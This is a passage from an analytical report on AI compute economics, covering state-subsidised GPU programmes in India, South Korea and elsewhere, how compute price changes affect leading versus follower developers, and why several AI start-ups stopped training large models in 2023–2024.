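A developer with a 40% discount needs 6% of the leader's budget to reach the relative threshold. Developer C in the earlier example had $75 million for one run, compared with the leader's $900 million, and fell short of that threshold at both market prices. With 40% off the $3.00 price, it could buy 42 million hours, more than the 30 million it needed.

Governments have a limited number of subsidised chips to allocate. Once a developer has used up its allocation, it pays the market price for any additional compute, so the size of the allocation can matter more than the discount.

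### India's discounted hours

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.72 billion over five years (about $1.2 billion at ₹86 to the dollar, the rate used here for all rupee amounts). Cloud companies bid to supply chips, and the government pays part of the hourly price. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), start-ups and researchers can rent from a pool of more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 ($0.76) an hour, nearly a third of the global average.

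The ₹65 figure is probably an average across chips of very different speeds. The average bid was ₹115.85 an hour, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, and the government's usual 40% subsidy would reduce that to about ₹70. The lowest bid for an H100 was around ₹140 ($1.63) an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), which the same subsidy would reduce to about ₹84 ($0.98).

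Developers of large general-purpose models seem to get better terms. The mission chose 12 organisations to build Indian models, including the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the company's financial and compute support at ₹246.72 crore, or $29 million. The smaller sum is 40% of the larger. Outlook Business's *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* cites an unnamed insider who said the state pays the whole compute bill for large general-purpose models and 40% for other uses, which would explain the difference. The larger sum is probably the full bill, since it comes to ₹138 per chip-hour, almost exactly the H100 bid price.

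Sarvam used these chips to train two mixture-of-experts models from scratch, and released their weights. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 12 trillion training tokens for the larger model and 16 trillion for the smaller. In April 2026 the larger model scored 18 on the Intelligence Index and the smaller scored 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam's previous model, built on a Mistral model, scored 8. GPT-5.2 scored 51 when version 4.0 of the index came out, so Sarvam's models were far from the frontier even if the index had changed slightly since.

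The company's own results look much better. Sarvam reports 78.7% on GPQA Diamond for its larger model, slightly above the 76.3% that Arcee reports for Trinity-Large-Thinking. But Trinity scored higher on the Intelligence Index, at 31.9. The index covers more kinds of task, including some at which Sarvam's model is weaker. On the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for example, Sarvam reports 45%, against Trinity's 63%.

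The Press Information Bureau also names BharatGen, a group of universities and institutes led by IIT Bombay, among the 12, but does not give the size of its allocation. AI Tech Connect, a small website, lists it as ₹988.6 crore ($115 million), four times Sarvam's support.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea lends chips to a few teams and eliminates some at each stage. The government launched its sovereign foundation-model contest in June 2025 and chose five teams from 15 applicants that August: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud also leased chips to the other three for the first stage, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. The teams had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, so the target rises as frontier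 models improve.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the science ministry eliminated the two companies in January 2026. Motif Technologies, a small company, joined the race in February. The ministry eliminated Motif too in August, although its model, Motif 3, scored highest of the four remaining models on the independent Intelligence Index. Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026).

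None of them reached the target, which Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) puts at a score of more than 57. The best Claude model scored 63 at the time. But Motif 3 came within six points of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which both scored 53 that month. That is the closest any of these national models has come to the frontier, and Motif built the model in about six months.

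Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry eliminated Motif because of its relatively low usability score. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users awarded the rest. A government may reasonably prefer a less capable model that people find easier to use if it mainly wants models for public services and industry, but it has less reason to do so if it wants a near-frontier developer.

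By October the ministry had decided that the contest was not enough to keep up with the leaders. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but will focus on industry-specific models. A separate frontier programme will start in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). That covers 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, and 800 billion won for training data. The state will take shares in the project, and the companies involved must match its investment with private money. Parliament still has to approve the budget.

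The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per GPU, nine times the $31,250 that an H100 costs with its share of the server and network. Rubin chips are more expensive than H100s, and the budget presumably also covers buildings, power and operation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the government has no specific plan yet for distributing the chips.

### Supercomputers, grants and state capital

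Switzerland gave its developers time on Alps, a public supercomputer built for science. The federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre used it to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

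Developers who get free time on a supercomputer still have to do engineering work to use it. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* how the Apertus team had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network before the machine could handle a long training run. They call Apertus the first academic model of its size. Later projects on Alps can build on this engineering work.

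The European Union also offers time on shared supercomputers. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to chips and technical help. Individual allocations have been small. In 2024 the European Commission awarded four start-ups a total of 8 million GPU-hours. If they shared it equally, each got 2 million, which is less than DeepSeek-V3's training took, and on slower chips. The planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 advanced chips each, enough for a near-frontier run. However, the Commission wants private investors to pay most of the cost, so developers can't count on free or heavily discounted use.

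Japan's economy ministry pays part of the compute bill for selected projects through GENIAC, a programme it started in February 2024. It supported 10 projects in the first round and 20 in the second. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, used first-round support to train PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as Arcee's Trinity Large and about 6% of the estimate for GPT-4.

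The Gulf states provide capital rather than discounted chips. A government that owns or funds a developer can pay market prices for as many chips as it can get. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100s. The run took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18% of GPT-4's estimated total, which put Falcon above the near-frontier compute threshold of its day. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up its own AI company, Humain, in 2025. Lower chip prices save such developers money but are less likely to affect whether they train a model. The need for US export licences for advanced chips has limited them more than price has.

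### How much training the allocations can pay for

The formula for GPU-hours also works in reverse, turning an allocation of chips into training compute. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could run for about 17.9 million chip-hours in six months. At 25% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, they would perform:

17.9 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.25 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table compares this with the Korean allocations and with the near-frontier threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second for the B200 chips that Korea lends, and uses the same figure as a cautious minimum for the newer Vera Rubin.

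| Allocation | Chip-hours | FLOP at 25% utilisation | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam: 4,096 H100s for six months | 17.9 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 32% |
| Korean team in 2026: 768 B200s for six months | 3.4 million | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Korean finalist in 2027: 1,000 B200s for a year | 8.8 million | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| Korea's frontier programme: 10,000 Vera Rubin chips for 90 days | 21.6 million | at least 4.4 × 10²⁵ | at least 87% |

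Korean reports are unclear on whether each team had 768 chips in 2026 or all the teams shared 768. The table's figure of 768 per team is an assumption, based on the ministry's plan to give each finalist 1,000.

Sarvam's allocation provided more compute than the 10²⁵ FLOP DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, a model near the frontier. But according to Sarvam AI, its larger model has only 10.3 billion active parameters, and its smaller one has 2.4 billion. Pre-training them took about 7.4 × 10²³ and 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a total of less than 10²⁴. All 4,096 chips could have done this in 11 days at 25% utilisation, so the two final runs account for about 6% of the allocation.

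Experiments probably took much of the rest of Sarvam's allocation. But even if Sarvam's R&D compute was ten times the compute in its final runs, which is the top of the range for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, more than a third of the allocation would remain unexplained. Sarvam also used compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and it may have trained its speech models on the same chips. Low utilisation is another likely reason for the gap. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes unreliable early clusters and chips that often waited for data. NVIDIA has a reason to exaggerate these problems because it is advertising its own remedies, but Arcee had similar difficulties with its first large run.

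Sarvam's case suggests that chips alone would not have put it near the frontier. A more experienced team with the same allocation could have attempted a model of V4-Pro's size, but would have had little compute left for experiments.

Korea's frontier programme is much larger, with 10,000 chips that could probably complete a run at the threshold in less than three months. But the threshold is based on Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the threshold will have risen severalfold by the time the Korean developer finishes its first model.

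### Whether the programmes are worth their cost

Supporters argue that commercial developers neglect smaller languages. Sarvam tested its models against other open models in 22 Indian languages, and a Gemini model used as the judge preferred the larger Sarvam model in about 90% of comparisons. Sarvam chose the rival models and wrote the test, which had only 110 source questions, translated into each language. The company also claims that its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, divides Indian words into fewer pieces than other open models' tokenisers do. Using fewer tokens lowers the cost of every answer, whatever the model's general ability.

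A government could get some of these benefits more cheaply by adapting an open-weight model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University suggests that Korea consider upgrading existing models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Training from scratch makes a country less dependent on foreign companies' releases, although nearly all the chips in these programmes still come from Nvidia. Upstage has begun to use chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI, which reduces the dependence on Nvidia a little.

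The skills that teams gain from subsidised training may be worth more than their first models. After its subsidised runs, Sarvam raised $234 million from investors led by HCLTech, according to The Free Press Journal. That is eight times the value of its public support. Investors might have backed Sarvam without the subsidy, but they could now judge it by models it had trained.

The Indian programme is open to criticism for spreading its chips thinly. New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that it had 190 approved projects in March 2026, 78 of them with government bodies. Dividing the 38,231 GPUs equally would give each project about 200. The 12,896 H100s from the first round of bidding could complete a near-frontier run in about six months at 25% utilisation, but only if they formed one cluster, and ten companies supply the chips from that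 round.

The subsidies are spread unevenly across the projects. Outlook Business reported that the mission had paid out about ₹111.85 crore. Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore would have been 88% of that, if the total included Sarvam. This large share helps explain why Sarvam could train models of this size.

Government schedules are also slow compared with AI development. The Korean science minister announced the frontier programme in July 2026, eight months before it is due to begin. The largest training runs usually about triple in size in that time. The ministry plans to choose a lead developer after parliament passes the budget, possibly as early as February, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

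Developers also can't be sure the support will last. Korea's proposed 2027 budget puts the money for new chips in the frontier programme, not the contest. Ryu says each finalist will still get 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027, but the contest's rules let the government reduce or suspend support if its budget changes. A team that loses its chips between training runs has to rent at market prices or stop. Korea plans to take shares in its frontier project, which could give the state more reason to keep funding it, since withdrawing would reduce the value of its investment.

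### What rising and falling prices do to a subsidy

The price rise of 2026 made existing allocations more valuable. Sarvam's 17.9 million H100-hours would have cost $30 million at the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, and $49 million at the December 2026 estimate of $2.75.

Higher prices also gave Indian suppliers a reason to serve other customers. A company that had bid to supply H100s at ₹140 ($1.63) an hour could earn perhaps a dollar more per hour on the open market. According to Business Standard, the government agreed in October to let suppliers offer capacity worldwide at commercial rates. Officials cited weak demand, and one said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

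Indian companies complained of the opposite problem that same month. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) describes start-ups that waited three to four months for GPUs. The payments company Juspay had money for more chips but expected to wait up to six months. Both accounts may be true. Some companies wanted their own chips, while the mission only lends them to approved applicants. Its pool also includes less popular types, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, and a subsidised price doesn't help a developer that can't get the right chips in time.

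New programmes get fewer chips for their money when hardware prices rise. Nvidia has reportedly told large customers that servers with Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027, just as Korea plans to buy. Financial Express' *Nvidia hike puts India AI build-out under pressure* estimates that this would raise the cost of an Indian AI data centre by 8% to 12%. If Korea's costs rose by the same percentage, its 3.9 trillion won would buy roughly 700 to 1,100 fewer GPUs than planned.

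If rents fell instead, a government that rents chips could give each developer more hours for the same money. A government that had bought chips at the peak would have overpaid, though its developers could still use them. India is taking on a similar risk without buying hardware. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government will commit to buying five years of chip time from the winners. At the earlier average bid of ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the mission's budget. If the market price halved in the second year, the government would still owe the agreed amount.

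In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) criticises the IndiaAI Mission for putting over 40% of its budget into compute while neglecting data. He argues that competition makes compute cheaper anyway, so subsidising it mostly gives developers access a few years sooner. He considers India's many languages its real advantage in AI. His argument is strong over the long run, since the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. It was weaker when he published it in August 2026, because chip rental prices were rising and Indian start-ups were queueing for GPUs. Waiting for cheaper compute would also delay the experience that teams like Sarvam's gain from a large training run.

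A lasting fall in chip rental prices would strengthen his case. At $1 an hour, Sarvam's whole allocation would cost $18 million, less than a tenth of what the company later raised from private investors. Sarvam could then pay for the chips itself, and public money might do more good if spent on universities or language data. A 40% discount on a run with a tenth of Grok 4's chip-hours would save a developer $10 million at $1 an hour, compared with $27 million at $2.75.

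## How leading developers respond when compute gets cheaper

A fall in the market price of compute, unlike a subsidy, also helps the leading laboratories, so its effect on the number of near-frontier developers depends on how the leaders use the savings.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, examined a similar question about data. If AI systems could learn from less data, it seems obvious that companies with little data would catch up with those that have a lot. Tucker and colleagues found this only partly right, because the companies with a lot of data would get better systems as well. Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money spent on training compute. They write a model's performance *p* as:

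*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on compute, *f*ₕ converts it into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts those into performance, such as accuracy on a test. A lower rental price changes *f*ₕ, and better algorithms change *f*ₐ.

Either change has two effects. The access effect lets a developer reach a given performance for less money. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets a developer reach higher performance for the same money.

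A hypothetical example shows both effects. Suppose each doubling of chip-hours adds 10 points to a model's score, so the score is 10 × log₂(millions of chip-hours). The price of a chip-hour then falls from $2 to $1.

| Developer | Budget | Chip-hours at $2 | Score | Chip-hours at $1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $512 million | 256 million | 80 | 512 million | 90 |
| Medium | $64 million | 32 million | 50 | 64 million | 60 |
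| Small | $8 million | 4 million | 20 | 8 million | 30 |

When compute gets cheaper, the cost of training a model that scores 60 drops from $128 million to $64 million, so the medium developer can now afford one. The large developer can now train a model that scores 90, which no developer could afford before. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

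The gap between the large and medium developers stays at 30 points (10 × log₂(512 ÷ 64) = 30) because it depends only on the ratio of their budgets, as the relative compute threshold does. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed the same kind of logarithmic curve for their capability scale. Cheaper compute narrows the gap if the benefit of extra compute shrinks faster than this curve implies, and widens it if the benefit shrinks more slowly.

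### When the leader's advantage shrinks or grows

The example also assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone uses the same methods and that a higher score is always useful. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Large | Medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Price halves | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Price halves, but scores above 80 have no practical value | 80 | 60 | 20 |
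| Price halves, and the large developer has a secret method that halves the compute it needs | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Price halves, and the large developer quadruples its budget | 110 | 60 | 50 |

Followers can catch up mainly where there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a noticeable advantage. However, Tucker and colleagues point out that small gains near a ceiling can be very valuable. A system that is right 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 999. For a software agent that has to get 100 steps right in a row, the same improvement in accuracy at each step raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%.

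General-purpose models show little sign of having reached such a ceiling. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It attributes part of the growth to better models and part to wider use of existing ones, but can't separate the two. Still, customers would have little reason to pay the leaders' prices if cheaper models were just as useful to them.

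Leading developers have become more reluctant to publish their methods, which adds to their advantage. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies that design their own chips, such as Google, may also pay less for compute than anyone who rents it from them.

A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to a rival inconvenient. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, cheaper compute changes little because it doesn't change the ranking of developers. The AI market is already concentrated. According to You and Bye, all companies devoted to developing models, except the leaders, had annualised revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

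Large companies also earn more from the same improvement. If a better model raises sales by 5%, it adds $500 million a year for a company with annual sales of $10 billion, but only $500,000 for one with annual sales of $10 million. The large company can therefore justify a much more expensive training run.

### Leaders spent more when prices fell and when they rose

Leading developers have increased their spending on training even though a dollar has bought more compute each year. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

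At OpenAI, for example, little of this expansion came from lower rents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, H100 contract prices fell enough for a fixed budget to cover about 1.75 times as many chips. The remaining growth, about tenfold, came mostly from higher spending and partly from newer chips that do more work per dollar.

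Compute rental prices rose in 2026, yet OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. Leading developers' budgets therefore seem to depend much more on revenue and investment than on chip prices. If prices fell but these developers' funding did not, they would probably not spend less.

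### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity each leading laboratory used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column compares each estimate with the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
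| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the five laboratories' share rises to 51%. It is therefore likely but not certain that the laboratories used less than half.

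Other companies use the rest of the AI compute to run open-weight models, generate images and video, train smaller language models and choose what people see on social media, among other things. As long as this capacity exists, the leaders can outbid its current users and expand their own compute faster than the chip industry grows. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

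This competition raises the price for everyone else. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. According to SemiAnalysis, the leaders mostly sign contracts for four or five years, while smaller laboratories usually sign for one to three. But when the leaders run short, they also rent on shorter terms, which puts them in competition with newcomers for chips. CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July. By August, several customers were competing for every GPU it installed, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

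The leading developers' share of world compute could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, because the chip industry would struggle to grow that fast for so long and other customers have reserved much of the existing capacity.

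Even in this scenario, the compute left for everyone else would grow almost 50-fold in five years. A fixed capability would become much easier for other developers to reach, but those trying to stay within a tenth of the leaders' compute would fall behind.

Once the leaders hold most of the available compute, their capacity can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling capacity, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If it can't, the near-frontier compute threshold will rise more slowly, and that would help followers that can still get chips.

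### Long contracts and a sudden fall in price

A sudden fall in compute prices gives newcomers an advantage that a gradual fall does not. CoreWeave built its business on take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for their reserved chips whether or not they use them. A typical large contract lasts five years. At the end of June 2026, customers had committed to pay CoreWeave $104 billion, and contracts covering very little of its fleet were due for renewal. If rents collapsed, these customers would keep paying the old price while newcomers paid the lower one.

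Suppose a leader has already committed a share *c* of its budget at the old price and spends the rest at the new price. If *r* is the new price divided by the old one, the budget a newcomer needs to buy a tenth of the leader's compute is:

share of the leader's budget = (1 − *c* + *c* × *r*) ÷ 10

| Share of leader's budget already committed | Price halves | Price falls to a quarter | Price rises by 60% |
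|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 13% |
| 80% | 6% | 4% | 15% |

If a leader has committed 80% of its budget before the price halves, the newcomer needs 6% of that budget to reach a tenth of the leader's compute, the same share as with a 40% subsidy. The last column shows what happens when prices rise, as they did by roughly 60% between October 2025 and December 2026. A leader that had signed long contracts before the rise kept its low price, which made it harder for a newcomer to reach a tenth of its compute.

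A newcomer's advantage from a price fall doesn't last long if leaders keep spending more. In the 80% case, a leader cancels the advantage by raising its total budget by 40%. A leader that triples its spending every year, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, reaches that increase in less than four months. If the leader's spending stays flat and a fifth of its old contracts expire each year, the newcomer still has some advantage after two years, when it needs 7.6% of the leader's budget.

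Many second-tier developers would not share this advantage. SemiAnalysis reports that during the 2026 shortage, smaller laboratories increasingly sought contracts of more than four years and agreed to pay over 20% in advance. These contracts would tie them to high prices too. Companies that had not yet rented a large cluster would benefit most, but they also have the least experience of using one.

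Large contracts may also be easier to leave than they look. According to Sen, Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029, but Elon Musk said the agreements are fairly short-term and either party can end them. Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that their deal would not extend beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic would very likely keep renting and even wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). If leading developers can give up expensive capacity at short notice, they can also switch quickly to cheaper compute.

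Newcomers may not get the lowest compute prices. SpaceX's November price cut for small Blackwell clusters did not apply to its long contracts. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), the investment research firm New Street Research saw the cut as bringing small customers closer to the lower rates that Anthropic and Google already paid. Part of the price fall therefore only reduced small customers' existing disadvantage.

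Chinese developers, including several of the closest followers, may not benefit at all from cheaper compute. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. The rule applies to new contracts, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* adds that one proposal would have required Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Export rules could therefore create a surplus of chips in one market and a shortage in another.

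### Whether leaders would cut their spending

The leaders' response to a collapse in compute rental prices would depend on its cause. If prices fell only because chip factories produced more than expected, the leaders would still have their revenue and would probably buy more compute. Nebius's chief revenue officer told CNBC in October that the company expected to sell all the capacity it will open in 2027, Ko reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Nebius has an interest in saying so, but SpaceX was also expanding. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that Musk said during that month's share sell-off that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

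If compute rents collapsed because investors had stopped funding AI, some leaders would have to cut back. Labs that rely on outside money would be hit harder than Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, whose parent companies earn large profits elsewhere. CoreWeave's borrowing costs had already jumped in October, according to Ko. But a newcomer would face the same reluctant investors unless a government or a rich parent company paid for its chips.

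Long contracts would also limit how far the leaders' compute could fall. A leader that has committed 80% of its budget would keep 80% of its chips even if it stopped all other spending. If the price had halved, a newcomer could then buy a tenth of the leader's compute for 4% of the leader's old budget, down from 10%, provided the newcomer still had funding.

Even a leading developer that rents no new chips could train larger models. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. If demand for its products fell sharply, it could nearly double its compute for research and training by moving those chips over, as long as it could still afford to rent them.

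## Who entered and who left as prices moved

In most of the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, companies either started training large models while H100 rental prices were rising or gave up while prices were falling. This suggests that cheap chips alone are not enough to bring in more developers.

### Entries and exits since 2023

Many developers entered in 2023, when chips were scarce and a one-year H100 contract cost about $3 an hour. Osawa and Yang reported in *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector* that dozens of Chinese start-ups were building language models that year, in what local media called "a war of 100 models". DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral, xAI and 01.AI all started in 2023. By July, 01.AI, a Beijing company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had tested a 10-billion-parameter model and was scaling it up to between 30 and 70 billion, TMTPost (2023)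 reported.

The table lists companies that gave a reason for entering or leaving. The last column shows the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's contract prices around that date.

| Date | Developer | Decision | Stated reason | H100-hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 01.AI | Entered | To build a platform on its own models | $2.98 |
| March 2024 | Inflection | Turned to custom models for businesses | Demand from businesses | $2.35–2.98 |
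| June 2024 | Adept | Stopped building new general models | Fundraising would take too much attention | $2.35 |
| August–October 2024 | Character.AI | Stopped training its own large models | Too expensive | $2.00–2.35 |
| Late August 2024 | Aleph Alpha | Made its own models secondary | A European model is not a business by itself | $2.00–2.35 |
| December 2024 | 01.AI | Gave up its largest models | Only technology giants can afford them | $2.00 |
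| July 2025 | Arcee | Entered | Customers' worries about Chinese models | $1.70–1.95 |

All five exits came within ten months, and H100 rents fell by a third between late 2023 and late 2024. There may have been more exits. In October 2024, KrASIA's *Two of China's AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth* reported, without naming them, that two of China's six best-known AI start-ups had cut back their pre-training teams. One may have been 01.AI.

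Seven decisions are too few for statistical analysis, and the table omits companies that never started because chips were too expensive. More developers might have left if rents had stayed at $3. Some exits were only partial. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, said a year later that the company would not join the race to build 500,000-GPU systems but was still training models larger than its earlier ones, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). Aleph Alpha and 01.AI also planned to keep training models. Cheaper chips may have helped these companies continue on a smaller scale, but did not keep them competing for the frontier.

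### Why five companies gave up

Character.AI, which makes chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, blamed the cost most directly. Its interim chief executive said that training frontier models had become hard to finance even for a very well-funded start-up (Lazzaro, 2024, *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*). The company had raised $150 million the year before. Renting the chips for GPT-4's final training run alone would have cost over $78 million.

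Rents fell, but compute in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. After one year, a developer renting H100s needed about 3.4 times its previous budget (5 × $2.00 ÷ $2.98) to keep the same share of a leader's compute. Newer chips reduced that factor by offering more compute per dollar, but the cost of the largest runs still rose 2.4-fold a year.

01.AI is the clearest test because it owned no chips and trained its models through cloud services, as Lee explained in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. It could benefit from lower rents as soon as its contracts allowed, although US export rules may have kept Chinese rents from falling as far as the rents SemiAnalysis reported. Lee still concluded that training ever larger models cost too much for a start-up and brought diminishing returns, and he said 01.AI would train nothing larger than Yi-Lightning, its main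 model of 2024.

These companies also had little revenue to pay for training. 01.AI's sales in 2024 were about $14 million. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had projected €5.9 million for 2023 but took in less than €1 million (Bergen, 2024, *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*). Of the more than $500 million investment it had announced, only €110 million was equity. Another €300 million was a ten-year research grant, and the rest consisted of revenue guarantees from its investors. Some people close to Aleph Alpha also blamed slow decisions, which cheaper chips would not have fixed.

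Free open-weight models gave companies another reason to stop pre-training their own models. Lee argued in an interview reposted by Longport that no company should keep pre-training once its results no longer beat open-source models. By 2025 his company had made DeepSeek's models its "primary bet", according to The Decoder. Character.AI also reduced its development costs by switching to models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in early 2025 that the models people had celebrated six months before were now "worth zero", according to BeBeez.

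DeepSeek cannot have caused these exits, because it released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, after all five companies had changed course. Earlier open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, may have influenced the later exits.

In four of the five cases, a larger company took on much of the team. Two of Inflection's three founders left to start a new AI division at Microsoft. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced their departure and the company's turn to business customers without mentioning the cost of compute. Google hired Character.AI's founders and about 30 of its researchers. At 01.AI, the people who trained the largest models moved to a joint laboratory led by Alibaba. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who put the pre-training team at about 60 people. White described the knowledge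 needed to train such models as close to alchemy, passed from person to person. He has an interest in making Inflection's remaining expertise sound rare, but a company that loses most of its specialists cannot replace them by renting cheaper chips.

It is hard to tell whether these departures caused the exits or resulted from them. Character.AI publicly blamed costs only in October 2024, two months after Google hired its researchers. At Adept, which built software agents for office work, the money problem seems to have come first. The company said that continuing to build general models would have required it to focus on fundraising, and it had reportedly discussed deals with Meta and Microsoft before its founders joined Amazon (GeekWire, *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*). Adept's investors were due to recover the $414 million they had put in (Albergotti,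 2024, *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*). Such terms make it easier for a start-up to quit before it runs out of money.

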